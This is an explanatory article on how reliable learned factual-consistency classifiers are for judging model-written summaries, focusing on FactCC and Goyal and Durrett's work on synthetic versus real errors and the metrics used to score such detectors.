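# How reliable are learned factual-consistency classifiers as evaluators of model outputs?

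## What a factual-consistency classifier does and how its errors are counted

A factual-consistency classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how well a source document supports a text that a language model wrote from it. The text is usually a summary, but it can also be an answer drawn from retrieved documents or a reply in a conversation. Developers use the scores to rank language models and to filter training data, and sometimes as a reward during training. These uses all depend on the classifier catching the mistakes that models actually make. How well it does this depends partly on the classifier and partly on what counts as a mistake.

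### Consistency and correctness

A text is factually consistent with a source when the source supports everything in it. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of consistency metrics on eleven datasets, applies this definition strictly and judges a text only against its source. Factual correctness, by contrast, is agreement with the world. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage claiming that water has a smell. A summary that repeats the claim is consistent with the passage even though the claim is false, while one that correctly describes water as odourless is inconsistent. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for both inconsistency and factual error, which causes much confusion. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a recent survey of hallucination detection, separates them as failures of "source faithfulness" and of "factuality".

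Inconsistencies are either intrinsic errors, which misrepresent or contradict the source, or extrinsic errors, which add something the source does not contain. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both with summaries of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This error is intrinsic because the article mentions Khan, but as a likely rival and not as a former mayor. Another system called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which the paper classes as extrinsic because no Nigel appears in the article. One could object that the name also contradicts "Zac", so the boundary between the two types is less sharp than the labels suggest. A third system added that the election was in 2016, which is true but not in the article.

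Researchers disagree about whether to count an addition as an error if it is true but unsupported by the source. Maynez and colleagues argued for tolerating such additions. Honovich and colleagues count them as inconsistent, because judging their truth would depend on the annotator's knowledge and beliefs. The choice made little difference in 2020, since over 90% of the extrinsic errors that Maynez and colleagues found were false. It presumably matters more with newer models, which have learned more facts and so make more true additions.

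### From a score to a verdict

The classifier is a function f(D, S) that maps a document D and a text S to a number, usually between 0 and 1. The user picks a threshold t and counts S as consistent when f(D, S) is at least t. Raising t catches more inconsistent texts but also rejects more consistent ones. In *SUMMAC*, a benchmark that combines six human-labelled datasets, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2022) chose a separate threshold for each dataset, using held-out labelled examples. Someone who applies a classifier to new text without labels has to take a threshold from elsewhere, and the error rates measured with that threshold may not hold for the new text.

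The main reason to automate factual-consistency checks is cost. Maynez and colleagues trained their annotators in two pilot rounds, then collected three judgements on each of 2,500 summaries. Those summaries covered only 500 of the 11,334 articles in the test set, because judging them all would have cost too much. Laban and colleagues' detector processed about 430 documents a minute on a single graphics card.

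ROUGE, the standard automatic score for summaries, long predates consistency classifiers. It counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. It does not use the source, and one wrong word barely changes the score. In the Goldsmith example, a summary in which "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had already won the mayoralty scored 45.7 on the single-word version of ROUGE. A summary whose only marked error was calling Zac Goldsmith a "former" candidate scored 50.0. Across their whole sample, Maynez and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.20 between the ROUGE variants and human judgements of faithfulness. An off-the-shelf entailment model reached 0.43, which is still moderate.

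### Four families of detector

Entailment models were the first obvious candidates. They are trained on sentence pairs to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. They can miss errors when given whole documents, which are much longer than sentences. Laban and colleagues give an example with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support. Given both texts whole (summary-wise scoring), a competitive entailment model gave a probability of 0.91 that the document implied the summary. Laban and colleagues then scored each summary sentence against every document sentence and kept its highest score, which gave 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. Scoring the parts separately in this way, or splitting a text further into single claims, is called claim-wise scoring. The low third score identifies the unsupported sentence, but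 the method then averages the three scores to 0.67, so the summary would still pass a threshold of 0.5.

Question-answering metrics use one model to generate questions from the summary and a second to answer them from the source, then compare the answers with those in the summary. These methods share the weakness of averaging. Honovich and colleagues found that they missed some subtle errors because most of the questions about a summary still had matching answers.

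Specially trained classifiers learn from pairs of source and text labeled consistent or inconsistent. Human labels are scarce, so developers often create the inconsistent examples, some by rule and some with a language model. A typical method is to swap a name in a correct sentence or add a negation. The training examples may then differ from the ones in use, a problem called distribution shift. Belikova and Rykov point out that a synthetic set contains whatever errors its construction procedure produces, and a classifier that does well on it might not do well on the errors that models actually make.

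Finally, LLM judges are general language models that get the source, the text and an instruction, with no special training. They are convenient and have largely replaced the older question-answering pipelines, but they tend to confuse consistency with correctness. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested four large models of the GPT-4o generation and found that they often accepted statements that were true but absent from the source, because the statements agreed with what the models had learned in training.

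These families overlap. For example, the best detector in *SUMMAC* was an entailment model with a small extra layer trained on errors generated by rules.

### The two news datasets

Nearly all the early work used news summaries from two datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (Nallapati et al., 2016) created the CNN/DailyMail summaries by joining the human-written bullet points that accompanied each story into a summary of several sentences. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) created XSum from 226,711 BBC articles by removing each article's introductory sentence and using it as the summary.

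CNN/DailyMail summaries stay closer to the source article than XSum summaries do. About 17% of the words and 54% of the two-word sequences in CNN/DailyMail summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 36% and 83% in XSum. Copying the first few sentences of a story does well on CNN/DailyMail and badly on XSum. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) reports that factual errors become more frequent as a summary sentence overlaps less with its source.

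In XSum, the reference summary is the article's opening sentence, which is removed from the article. That sentence often contains facts that appear nowhere else, so the remaining text doesn't support them. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 76.9% of XSum's human-written references, and in 73% to 79% of the summaries written by systems trained on them. These figures depend on how the annotations are combined. Maynez and colleagues called a summary unfaithful only when all three annotators had marked the same word, which leaves about 23% of the 2,500 summaries as faithful. Honovich and colleagues took a majority vote over the same annotations and counted 10.2% as faithful.

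### Counting the errors

At a given threshold, a classifier's sensitivity (se) is the share of inconsistent texts it flags, and its specificity (sp) is the share of consistent texts it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. A missed error is an inconsistent text that the classifier passes.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries and 14% of them are wrong, close to the 15% in one of the CNN/DailyMail test sets that Laban and colleagues collected. Suppose also that the classifier has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 85%.

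| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 84 | 56 | 140 |
| Consistent | 129 | 731 | 860 |
| Total | 213 | 787 | 1,000 |

The classifier is right 815 times, a raw accuracy of 81.5%. A program that passed everything would score 86%, so raw accuracy is a poor guide when one class is much larger than the other, as it usually is in this field. The share of consistent summaries in the six *SUMMAC* datasets ranges from 6.6% to 90.6%. On balanced accuracy, always giving the same answer scores 50%, as does a coin toss, while the classifier in the example scores 72.5%. For comparison, the best detector on *SUMMAC* averaged 74.4% in 2022.

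The choice of measure can change which classifier looks best. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges of policy violations on a set where 8.3% of the responses were violations. The first judge had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 85%, and the second had 57% and 92%. The second judge missed more violations but had higher raw accuracy (90% against 85%), while the first had higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

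Balanced accuracy leaves out something that many users need, though. Anyone who filters data or publishes whatever passes will want to know how much of the passed text is wrong. With p for the true error rate, that share is

p(1 − se) / (p(1 − se) + (1 − p)sp)

In the example, 56 of the 787 passed summaries are wrong, or about 7%. The classifier halves the error rate from 14% but rejects 129 good summaries. If the two rates were swapped, so that sensitivity was 85% and specificity 60%, balanced accuracy would still be 72.5%. Only 21 of 537 passed summaries would then be wrong, about 4%, but 344 good summaries would be rejected. Which is better depends on how harmful a missed error is.

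The share also depends heavily on p. If 77% of summaries contain something unsupported, as in XSum-like data, about 61% of those the original classifier passes would be wrong, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. A pass can therefore be decent evidence of consistency when errors are rare but nearly worthless when they are common.

### Single texts and whole systems

Often nobody cares about the individual verdicts. A leaderboard needs only to put models in the right order, and for that a fairly bad classifier may do. The share of texts that it flags is

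y = se · p + (1 − sp)(1 − p)

so if two models have different true error rates, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by (se + sp − 1), as Collot and colleagues show. With the example's classifier the factor is 0.45. A model with 14% errors gets a measured rate of 21.3%, and a model with 10% errors gets 19.5%. Both figures are too high (correcting them takes a separate estimate of the classifier's own error rates), yet the order is right.

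This works only if sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) gives a related theoretical result that, for two-level verdicts, the ranking can be identified if the judge behaves the same way towards every candidate. Suppose instead that the better model rewords more freely and the classifier mistakes some of its rewording for error, so that specificity on its summaries is 80%. Its measured rate becomes 24%, and it ranks below the worse model.

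In machine translation, von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) argue in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* that a metric should measure every system on the same scale. They found that XCOMET, a leading automatic metric, did not, although it correlated well with human ratings of single segments. A score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human rating of −5.2 for the best Chinese-to-English system and −10.2 for the worst. XCOMET also moved the worst system up from fifteenth place to twelfth.

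So agreement on single texts and agreement on rankings need separate tests, and neither guarantees the other. Earlier studies had mostly found metrics to be good at ranking systems and poor on single texts. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) reports the reverse for a metric called MoverScore, which on one set of CNN/DailyMail summaries correlated with human judgement at 0.74 within documents and 0.05 across systems. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five current LLM judges re-judge 4,000 head-to-head comparisons between nine chatbots on which people had already voted. The task was to pick the preferred response, so the figures do not transfer directly to consistency. Agreement on single verdicts was low for every judge, with a median kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.22. Yet the rank correlation between the judges' rankings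 of the chatbots and the human ranking ranged from 0.89 for two judges to 0.17 for another.

Small differences between systems are the hardest to detect. In the invented example, a true gap of 4 percentage points shrank to 1.8. With 1,000 separate summaries per model, 1.8 points is about one standard error, so chance could easily reverse the order. With perfect labels on the same number of summaries, the gap would be nearly three standard errors. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found the same difficulty with ROUGE, whose correlation with human judgement was close to zero among pairs of systems with the small score differences common in practice.

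## FactCC: a classifier trained on errors made by rule

FactCC is an early consistency classifier that learned to recognise inconsistent sentences only from errors generated by rules. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), at the software company Salesforce, introduced it in the preprint *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. The conference version (2020) has the same title but some different numbers.

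Kryściński's group had already checked 200 machine-written summaries by hand for *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) and found consistency errors in 60 of them. But reliable labels for training a detector were expensive. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) needed 12 annotations per example to reach a kappa of 0.75 between annotators. The group therefore generated errors by rule instead of collecting labels by hand.

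### Making the training examples

The procedure uses news articles from CNN/DailyMail and needs no summaries. A program picks a random sentence from an article and stores it with the article as a consistent example, since an article supports its own sentences. It then paraphrases the sentence by back-translation, using Google's translation service to turn it into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and back into English. This usually changes some words but keeps the meaning, so the paraphrases also count as consistent. In one example, "some 200 badges" became "about 200 badges", and "city officials" became "municipal officials".

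The program then applies four rules to the original sentences and the paraphrases to create inconsistent examples.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a name | "Charlton coach Guy Luzon had said on Monday" | "Charlton coach Bordeaux had said on Monday" |
| Swap a number | a lien of 12.6 million dollars | a lien of 3.45 million dollars |
| Swap a pronoun | "his estranged wife Mona Dotcom" | "your estranged wife Mona Dotcom" |
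| Add or remove a negation | "Snow was predicted later in the weekend" | "Snow wasn't predicted later in the weekend" |

The replacement names and numbers come from the same article, so the classifier can't catch the error just by checking whether a name occurs there. But the rule for names puts people, places and institutions in one group, which is how Guy Luzon became "coach Bordeaux". A summarizer would rarely write that, or put "your" into a news report. The classifier may therefore have learned to spot some errors because they read oddly, without comparing the sentence with the article.

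Finally, the program adds noise by repeating or deleting random words, as in "Snow was was predicted". The labels stay the same, because the noise is meant to make the classifier tolerate clumsy writing. The procedure produced 1,003,355 examples without human labelling, and 50.2% of them were inconsistent.

### What the rules assume

Kryściński and colleagues chose the rules after studying the output of the summarizers of the time. They judged that these systems mostly paraphrased single sentences or short passages, citing Zhang, Yao and Yan's *On the Abstractiveness of Neural Document Summarization* (2018), among others. They thought most errors were wrong names, numbers and pronouns, while wrong negations and violations of common sense were less frequent. They gave no counts, but Cao, Dong and colleagues inspected 100 summaries from the same collection in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive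 Summarization Models* (2020) and also found that names, numbers, dates and pronouns were the most common sources of error.

The assumption about single sentences was a good one for CNN/DailyMail. *FEQA* reports that for four summarizers trained on that dataset, between 62% and 89% of each one's sentences were copies of a source sentence, pieces of one, or a source sentence with words deleted. The same analysis found no such sentences from three summarizers trained on XSum.

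The assumption about errors also fails on XSum. The swaps only rearrange material already in the article, so almost all the errors they produce are intrinsic. *FEQA* reports that contradictions of the source were more common in CNN/DailyMail summaries, and additions to it were more common in XSum summaries. FactCC's training data contained hardly any such additions.

Even on CNN/DailyMail, summarizers made a kind of error that none of the four rules produces. They often shortened sentences, which can change the meaning. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023) describes summaries from this dataset that became wrong because the summarizer dropped a modifier such as "half of". The noise step deletes words at random but labels the result consistent, so it may have taught the classifier to ignore some of these errors.

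### The classifier and its test set

FactCC adds a small classification layer to BERT-base, a general language model with 110 million parameters. It reads the article and one summary sentence together and labels the sentence consistent or inconsistent. Kryściński and colleagues wanted it to read the whole article because the evidence for a sentence may be spread over several places or depend on who "he" refers to.

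FactCC often can't process the whole article. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Hugging Face's *FactCC factuality prediction model*, a later reimplementation, cuts the article to fit. Laban and colleagues report that articles in FactCC's test set average 33.2 sentences, so many probably lose their ending. A summary sentence based on the missing part would have no support in the text the model receives.

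For testing, the researchers collected the output of ten summarizers, split the summaries into sentences, left out the unreadable ones and labelled the rest themselves. This gave 931 sentences for validation and 503 for the final test. They had also tried crowd workers, but the workers agreed too little for their labels to be useful. The researchers used the validation sentences to choose the best version of the model, so human labels had some influence on it.

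Cao and colleagues count 441 consistent and 62 inconsistent sentences in the test set, an error rate of about 12%. This rate is per sentence, whereas the 30% in the group's earlier check was per summary. If summaries have three sentences, each with an independent 12% chance of being wrong, about a third of them will contain an error.

### Results on the two news datasets

For comparison, Kryściński and colleagues trained the same BERT model on two human-written datasets, MNLI (a standard set of sentence pairs for entailment) and FEVER (a fact-checking dataset). They also tested FactCCX, a version of FactCC that marks the relevant passages. The XSum labels came from Maynez and colleagues. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

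| Model | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on MNLI | 51.39 | 59.92 |
| BERT trained on FEVER | 52.07 | 55.23 |
| FactCC | 72.65 | 54.11 |
| FactCCX | 72.88 | 53.05 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the two models trained on human-written data scored barely above chance, and FactCC beat them by about 20 points. With only 62 inconsistent sentences, FactCC's score has a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way. That is far too small to account for its lead over the other two models, but the difference between FactCC and FactCCX is too small to be meaningful.

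On XSum, by contrast, the classifiers trained on MNLI and FEVER did better than FactCC, which was close to chance. Kryściński and colleagues had expected this, because MNLI and FEVER contain claims that people wrote in their own words, whereas the rules that generated FactCC's training data never produced a paraphrase that combined several sentences.

Other tests suggest that 72.65% was high even for CNN/DailyMail. Laban and colleagues tested a FactCC classifier built on RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT. It scored 75.9% on FactCC's own test set, but only 60% to 63% on three other sets of CNN/DailyMail summaries. Part of the drop may be because FactCC was trained on single sentences, while the labels in these sets apply to whole summaries. Annotators also applied different standards in different sets.

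The manufactured errors probably account for less of FactCC's lead than the table suggests. The comparison models were given entire articles, which entailment models are known to handle poorly. The researchers had also removed all "neutral" pairs from these models' training data, MNLI and FEVER. In neutral pairs the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim, as when a summary adds unsupported information.

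*Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020) tested the effect of input length on the same 503 sentences. A RoBERTa model trained on MNLI scored 51.92% when given the whole article and 69.87% when given the article sentence by sentence, which closed most of the gap with FactCC without any new training data. The same paper converted reading-comprehension questions about long passages into entailment examples, and a model trained on these reached 86.55%. This model was trained without rule-made errors, and it scored well above FactCC on FactCC's own test within a year of FactCC's preprint.

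### Two incompatible F1 scores

The preprint and the conference paper also report F1, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged sentences that are inconsistent). FactCC's F1 is 0.51 in the preprint and 0.86 in the conference paper, although its balanced accuracy is slightly lower in the second, at 72.65% compared with 74.15%.

Kryściński and colleagues note in their code repository that they fixed some misaligned examples in the hand-labelled data and recomputed the results, which probably explains the small fall in balanced accuracy. A correction of that size can't have raised F1 from 0.51 to 0.86, so the two versions probably calculated F1 differently. Cao and colleagues compare their own micro-averaged F1 directly with FactCC's 0.86, and Hugging Face's reimplementation uses the same average to reproduce the published results. With two classes, micro-averaged F1 is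 the same as raw accuracy.

If so, an accuracy of 0.86 and a balanced accuracy of 72.65% mean that FactCC caught about 34 of the 62 inconsistent sentences and wrongly flagged about 42 of the 441 consistent ones. The preprint's 0.51 fits an F1 calculated for the inconsistent class alone, with about 36 inconsistent sentences caught and 43 consistent ones wrongly flagged.

FactCC's F1 of 0.86 is therefore much less impressive than it looks. The model trained on MNLI also has an F1 of 0.86 in the conference paper, and by the same arithmetic it caught only about 3 of the 62 errors. A program that passed every sentence would score 0.88. Balanced accuracy is a safer measure here, and the counts are more informative still. FactCC caught about 55% of the errors (its sensitivity) and passed about 90% of the correct sentences (its specificity). Keeping only the sentences it passed would reduce the share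 of wrong ones from 12.3% of the 503 sentences to 6.6% of those kept.

The same confusion appears in later comparisons. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* lists FactCC's 0.51 next to 0.73 for its own best model, under the heading "macro F1". Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, and FactCC's would have been about 0.72.

### Choosing between two sentences

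A second test, from Falke and colleagues, has 373 items, each with a sentence from a CNN/DailyMail article and two summary sentences about it, one correct and one incorrect. A detector fails an item if it scores the incorrect sentence higher. The test needs no threshold and resembles choosing the best of several drafts.

FactCC got 30.0% of the pairs wrong. Kryściński and colleagues report 32.1% for BERT trained on MNLI and 34.3% for BERT trained on FEVER, and guessing would give 50%. FactCC's lead over the MNLI model amounts to about eight pairs, which could easily be chance. The MNLI model's disadvantage nearly disappeared in this test, where the source is a single sentence instead of a long article, which is further evidence that length was its main problem.

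*Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) quotes a human error rate of 16.1% on the pairs and reports 18.0% for a newer model trained on MNLI. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* reports that ChatGPT had passed the human score by 2023, so the test is now mainly of historical interest.

### Highlights for human checkers

The program that makes the training examples also records where in the article each sentence came from and which words it changed. FactCCX was trained on these records to mark the passage in the article that is relevant to a summary sentence, and the words in the sentence that seem wrong. One summary said that Angela Moore, a publicist, was back home resting with "his grandchildren", when the person at home was the musician B.B. King. FactCCX flagged the sentence and marked the error.

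Kryściński and colleagues tested the highlights on 100 sentences, half of them inconsistent, with three crowd workers for each. Workers rated the highlights in the article at least somewhat helpful in 92% of responses, and those in the summary sentence in 81%. With the highlights, average time per sentence fell from 225 to 178 seconds, and agreement between workers rose from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.25. They report this rise in agreement as 38%, but it is about 61%.

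Even the higher kappa is poor. Agreement could also have risen because all three workers saw the same highlights, whether or not the highlights were right. The study doesn't report whether the highlights made the workers' verdicts more accurate, which matters most to anyone who wants to use them.

### Where FactCC failed

Most of the FactCC mistakes that the researchers examined involved violations of common sense by the summarizer. People notice these easily, but they are hard to produce with a rule. For example, FactCC passed a sentence about a motorcyclist killed in a crash with "a tractor and a tractor". The sentence also claimed that the victim "has been named", when the police had released no such details.

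The second limit Kryściński and colleagues give in the preprint is that FactCC judges one sentence at a time, so it can miss errors that depend on several summary sentences. If a summary puts events in the wrong order, or uses "she" for the wrong person in the previous sentence, each sentence may look fine by itself. The conference version adds that FactCC often rejected correct sentences that were freely worded or drew on distant parts of the article.

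The published examples show FactCC both passing incorrect summaries and flagging correct ones. One article reported that North Korea accused Mexico of illegally holding a North Korean ship. A summarizer wrote that Mexico was accused of "using" the ship, and FactCC passed the summary. Only the verb was wrong, and none of the rules changes verbs. In another article, a doctor's lawyer called the allegations "completely unsubstantiated". FactCC flagged a summary that said the lawyer called the charges "baseless", which is a fair paraphrase.

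FactCC's papers don't report how well it did on fresh examples of the manufactured errors, so we can't tell how much worse it did on real ones. Cao and colleagues provide a rough idea, having trained a model to correct summaries with errors made by similar rules. It fully restored 62% of the artificially damaged summaries in its own test set, but corrected only 11 of the 62 inconsistent sentences in FactCC's test set. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* also concluded that errors made by rule do not cover the range of errors that models make.

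### Influence and later use

FactCC was nonetheless an advance in 2019. ROUGE did not check consistency, and the entailment models then available were nearly useless on whole articles. Kryściński and colleagues showed that a million rule-generated examples could train a detector that caught about half the errors with few false alarms, at least on the kind of summaries they had in mind. It was also much faster than the question-answering metrics. When Laban and colleagues timed them, a RoBERTa version of FactCC processed 13,900 documents a minute, compared with 23 to 34 for the question-answering metrics.

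The researchers released their code, training data, labelled test sentences and trained models. Repro is a library for rerunning published models, and its documentation page *Kryściński et al. (2019)* reports approximately the same results on the full test set. Laban and colleagues used 10,000 of the manufactured examples to train a small extra layer in their own detector, which scored 89.5% on FactCC's test set. The layer had only 50 parameters, so it could learn little about the peculiarities of the rules. Manufactured errors may be safer for adjusting a detector than for training it on the whole task.

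Other researchers also used FactCC to evaluate summaries, including on text for which its own paper had found it unreliable. *Multi-Fact Correction in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2020), for instance, reports FactCC scores of 73 to 74 for two summarizers on CNN/DailyMail and 23 to 24 for two on XSum. With a balanced accuracy of 54%, FactCC could barely distinguish faithful XSum summaries from unfaithful ones, although the low scores look plausible as overall rates, since people also judged only a small minority of such summaries faithful.

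## Goyal and Durrett's comparison of artificial and real errors

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, measured how much accuracy several detectors lost in moving from synthetic errors to real ones. The FactCC papers did not establish this for their own classifier. Goyal and Durrett first compared the errors in two kinds of synthetic training data with those that summarizers made. They then trained detectors on the synthetic data. The detectors scored over 90% on new synthetic examples, but only 64% to 77% on real CNN/DailyMail summaries and 51% to 54% on real XSum summaries, where 50% is chance.

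### Two ways to manufacture errors

Goyal and Durrett's "entity-centric" data comes from FactCC's rules. They used 50,000 of FactCC's own examples for CNN/DailyMail and applied the same rules to XSum to get a similar number.

The generation-centric data comes from a paraphrasing model, which rewords a human-written summary in several ways and ranks the results by probability. Goyal and Durrett took the tenth-best paraphrase and assumed that any new information in it was wrong. They reasoned that a language model's poor output should resemble a summarizer's mistakes more than a swapped name does. This gave them 40,000 examples for each dataset. Belikova and Rykov call errors "semi-natural" when a model really makes them, but under conditions that researchers chose to provoke them. The tenth-best paraphrases come close to fitting that definition.

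The assumption fails in some cases, since a low-ranked paraphrase can be clumsy but accurate. Goyal and Durrett had introduced the method a year earlier in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*. In that paper, their hand labels for 100 sentence pairs matched the automatic labels 82% of the time. Some disagreements arose because the procedure had labelled harmless synonyms as errors.

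### What the summarizers got wrong

For the hand analysis, Goyal and Durrett read 100 XSum summaries by BART, one of the best summarizers of the time, and 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries from the ten systems in FactCC's test collection. They sorted the errors by whether they affected a name or number, an event (who did what to whom), or some other noun phrase, and put garbled text in a fourth category. They marked each error in the first three categories as intrinsic or extrinsic. They illustrate the categories with an article about Apple's legal dispute in Australia. "Paul Telstra" is an intrinsic name error, because it merges the lawyer Paul Anastassiou with the phone company Telstra. A press conference that isn't in the article is an extrinsic event error.

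Of BART's errors on XSum, 60% were extrinsic, which is unsurprising because BART had learned from reference summaries full of unsupported additions. On CNN/DailyMail, only 14% of the summaries contained an error, and most of the errors were intrinsic errors about events. These typically arose when a summarizer shortened a sentence or fused two. For example, one summary put two Delaware boys in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The people and places come from the article, and only the relation between them is wrong.

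FactCC's rules produce few errors of either sort. Because the swaps only reuse material from the article, they don't reproduce most of the errors that models make on XSum. The swaps do produce intrinsic errors, but Goyal and Durrett found that almost all of the intrinsic event errors came from swapped pronouns. A detector trained on this data would have had few examples like the Virgin Islands sentence.

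These samples are small. At an error rate of 14%, a random 50 summaries would contain about seven wrong ones, so the breakdown by type for CNN/DailyMail may rest on very few cases. On 50 summaries, the two researchers agreed on what was an error 74% of the time, and then on its category 84% of the time. Still, the difference between mostly added and mostly rearranged content is large, and it fits what *FEQA* reported about the same two datasets.

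### A detector that checks one relation at a time

Goyal and Durrett tested two designs. The sentence-level model classifies the whole summary at once, as FactCC does. The other, dependency arc entailment (DAE), separately classifies each dependency arc in the summary, which is a grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its subject. A standard parser finds these arcs. For each arc, DAE combines the language model's internal representations of the two linked words and estimates the probability that the article supports the relation. If DAE classifies any arc as unsupported, the whole summary counts as inconsistent.

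In one of the paper's examples, DAE labels the link between "seven" and "games" as supported, because the article mentions seven games. It labels the link between "arrested" and "games" as unsupported, because the article doesn't describe any games being arrested. A reader can therefore see which part of the summary DAE flagged.

Training DAE takes a label for every arc. Where annotators or a program have marked the wrong words, an arc counts as wrong if it touches one of them. For data with only one label per summary, Goyal and Durrett built a variant called DAE-Weak. It assumes that every arc in a consistent summary is right, and that an inconsistent summary has at least one wrong arc among those that do not occur in the article. If p(a) is the probability that the article supports arc a, the probability of at least one wrong arc is

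1 − ∏ p(a)

with the product running over the arcs that are new in the summary. Training pushes this number up for inconsistent summaries.

DAE can only judge what a summary contains. Goyal and Durrett concede in their earlier paper that if a source reads "In the morning, he goes jogging" and the output is just "In the morning", the source supports every remaining arc. DAE could therefore also miss real inconsistencies, such as those caused by dropping "half of".

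### From synthetic errors to real ones

Both designs used ELECTRA, a language model with 110 million parameters, the same size as FactCC's BERT. The real CNN/DailyMail errors came from FactCC's 503 test sentences, and the real XSum errors came from 500 of the summaries Maynez and colleagues had annotated. The table gives balanced accuracy as a percentage.

| Training errors | Detector | CNN/DailyMail, synthetic | CNN/DailyMail, real | XSum, synthetic | XSum, real |
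|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC's rules | Sentence-level | 96.4 | 72.3 | 96.1 | 50.9 |
| FactCC's rules | DAE | 95.4 | 76.7 | 94.3 | 51.2 |
| FactCC's rules | DAE-Weak | 94.8 | 75.2 | 95.3 | 53.6 |
| Tenth-best paraphrases | Sentence-level | 91.2 | 64.4 | 97.9 | 54.2 |
| Tenth-best paraphrases | DAE | 97.3 | 72.1 | 97.1 | 53.0 |
| Tenth-best paraphrases | DAE-Weak | 97.8 | 71.1 | 95.9 | 51.6 |

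The detectors rank differently on synthetic errors than on real ones. On CNN/DailyMail, DAE-Weak trained on paraphrases had the highest score on synthetic errors, but it did worse on real errors than all three detectors trained on FactCC's rules. The paraphrases, though intended to be more realistic, were no better than the rules as training data on either dataset.

The scores on real CNN/DailyMail data are also somewhat inflated, because Goyal and Durrett saved several versions of each detector during training and chose the best one using FactCC's human-labelled validation sentences. During training, accuracy on synthetic examples rose steadily while accuracy on the human-labelled sentences fluctuated, so a developer with only synthetic data would not have known when to stop.

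On XSum, none of the six scores is clearly above chance. Few of these summaries are faithful, so the test set has only about 50 to 115 consistent examples, which gives each score a standard error of about 3 points.

The lack of extrinsic errors in the training data can't fully explain such low scores. With BART's mix of errors, a detector that caught every intrinsic error, missed every extrinsic one and raised no false alarms would have a sensitivity of about 40% and a balanced accuracy of about 70%. One of FactCC's other faults was probably that it rejected anything freely worded. Its low pass rate and near-chance balanced accuracy on XSum imply that it rejected roughly 70% of the faithful summaries.

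### What human labels changed

Goyal and Durrett then trained the same three detectors on the other 2,000 annotated XSum summaries. Balanced accuracy on the XSum test rose to 65.6% for the sentence-level model, 70.9% for DAE-Weak and 78.7% for DAE. Training on 2,000 human-labelled summaries therefore worked far better than training on 40,000 or 50,000 synthetic ones. DAE-Weak had the same summary-level labels as the sentence-level model, which suggests that about 5 points of DAE's 13-point advantage came from judging arcs separately and the other 8 from the annotators' word-level labels.

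DAE was less precise at locating errors. It found 75% of the words that annotators had marked as wrong, but annotators had marked only 58% of the words it flagged. Goyal and Durrett still used it to screen unsupported words out of a summarizer's training data.

Goyal and Durrett also tested detectors trained on human-labeled XSum summaries on CNN/DailyMail. The best reached only 55.9%, about 20 points below DAE trained on FactCC's rules, so training on human labels doesn't remove the problem of distribution shift. These detectors had learned mainly from errors that add information, while CNN/DailyMail summarizers mostly make errors when compressing the source. The classification threshold may also have contributed, since most of the training summaries were inconsistent but only about 12% of the test sentences were.

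Labels did transfer between summarizers trained on the same dataset. Goyal and Durrett tested DAE on each of four XSum summarizers. Without any labelled summaries from the summarizer under test, DAE scored between 74.1% and 85.3%, and adding 200 of that summarizer's own summaries made little difference. This is encouraging for anyone who can't label the output of every new model, but the test was easy. The annotated summaries cover only 500 articles, so the 2,000 training summaries from the other sources must have included other summaries of every test article.

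### Why held-out accuracy misleads

Training rewards a classifier for using anything that separates the two labels. A classifier can find the sentences that FactCC's program altered by comparing each one with the article, or by recognising traces of the alteration, as in "coach Bordeaux". New examples from the same program carry the same traces, so a high score on them can't show which method the classifier has learned.

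In *Falsesum*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) measured how well a classifier could do using the traces alone. They trained one on FactCC's data without the source articles. It got 82.15% of the labels right, compared with 50.84% for always choosing the more common label. Even a simple model that ignored word order got 60.36%. Goyal and Durrett's sentence-level model, which was given the articles, scored 96.4% on held-out examples of this kind. About two-thirds of its advantage over chance was therefore available from the wording alone. This doesn't prove that the model relied on the wording, but nothing in its training discouraged it from doing so.

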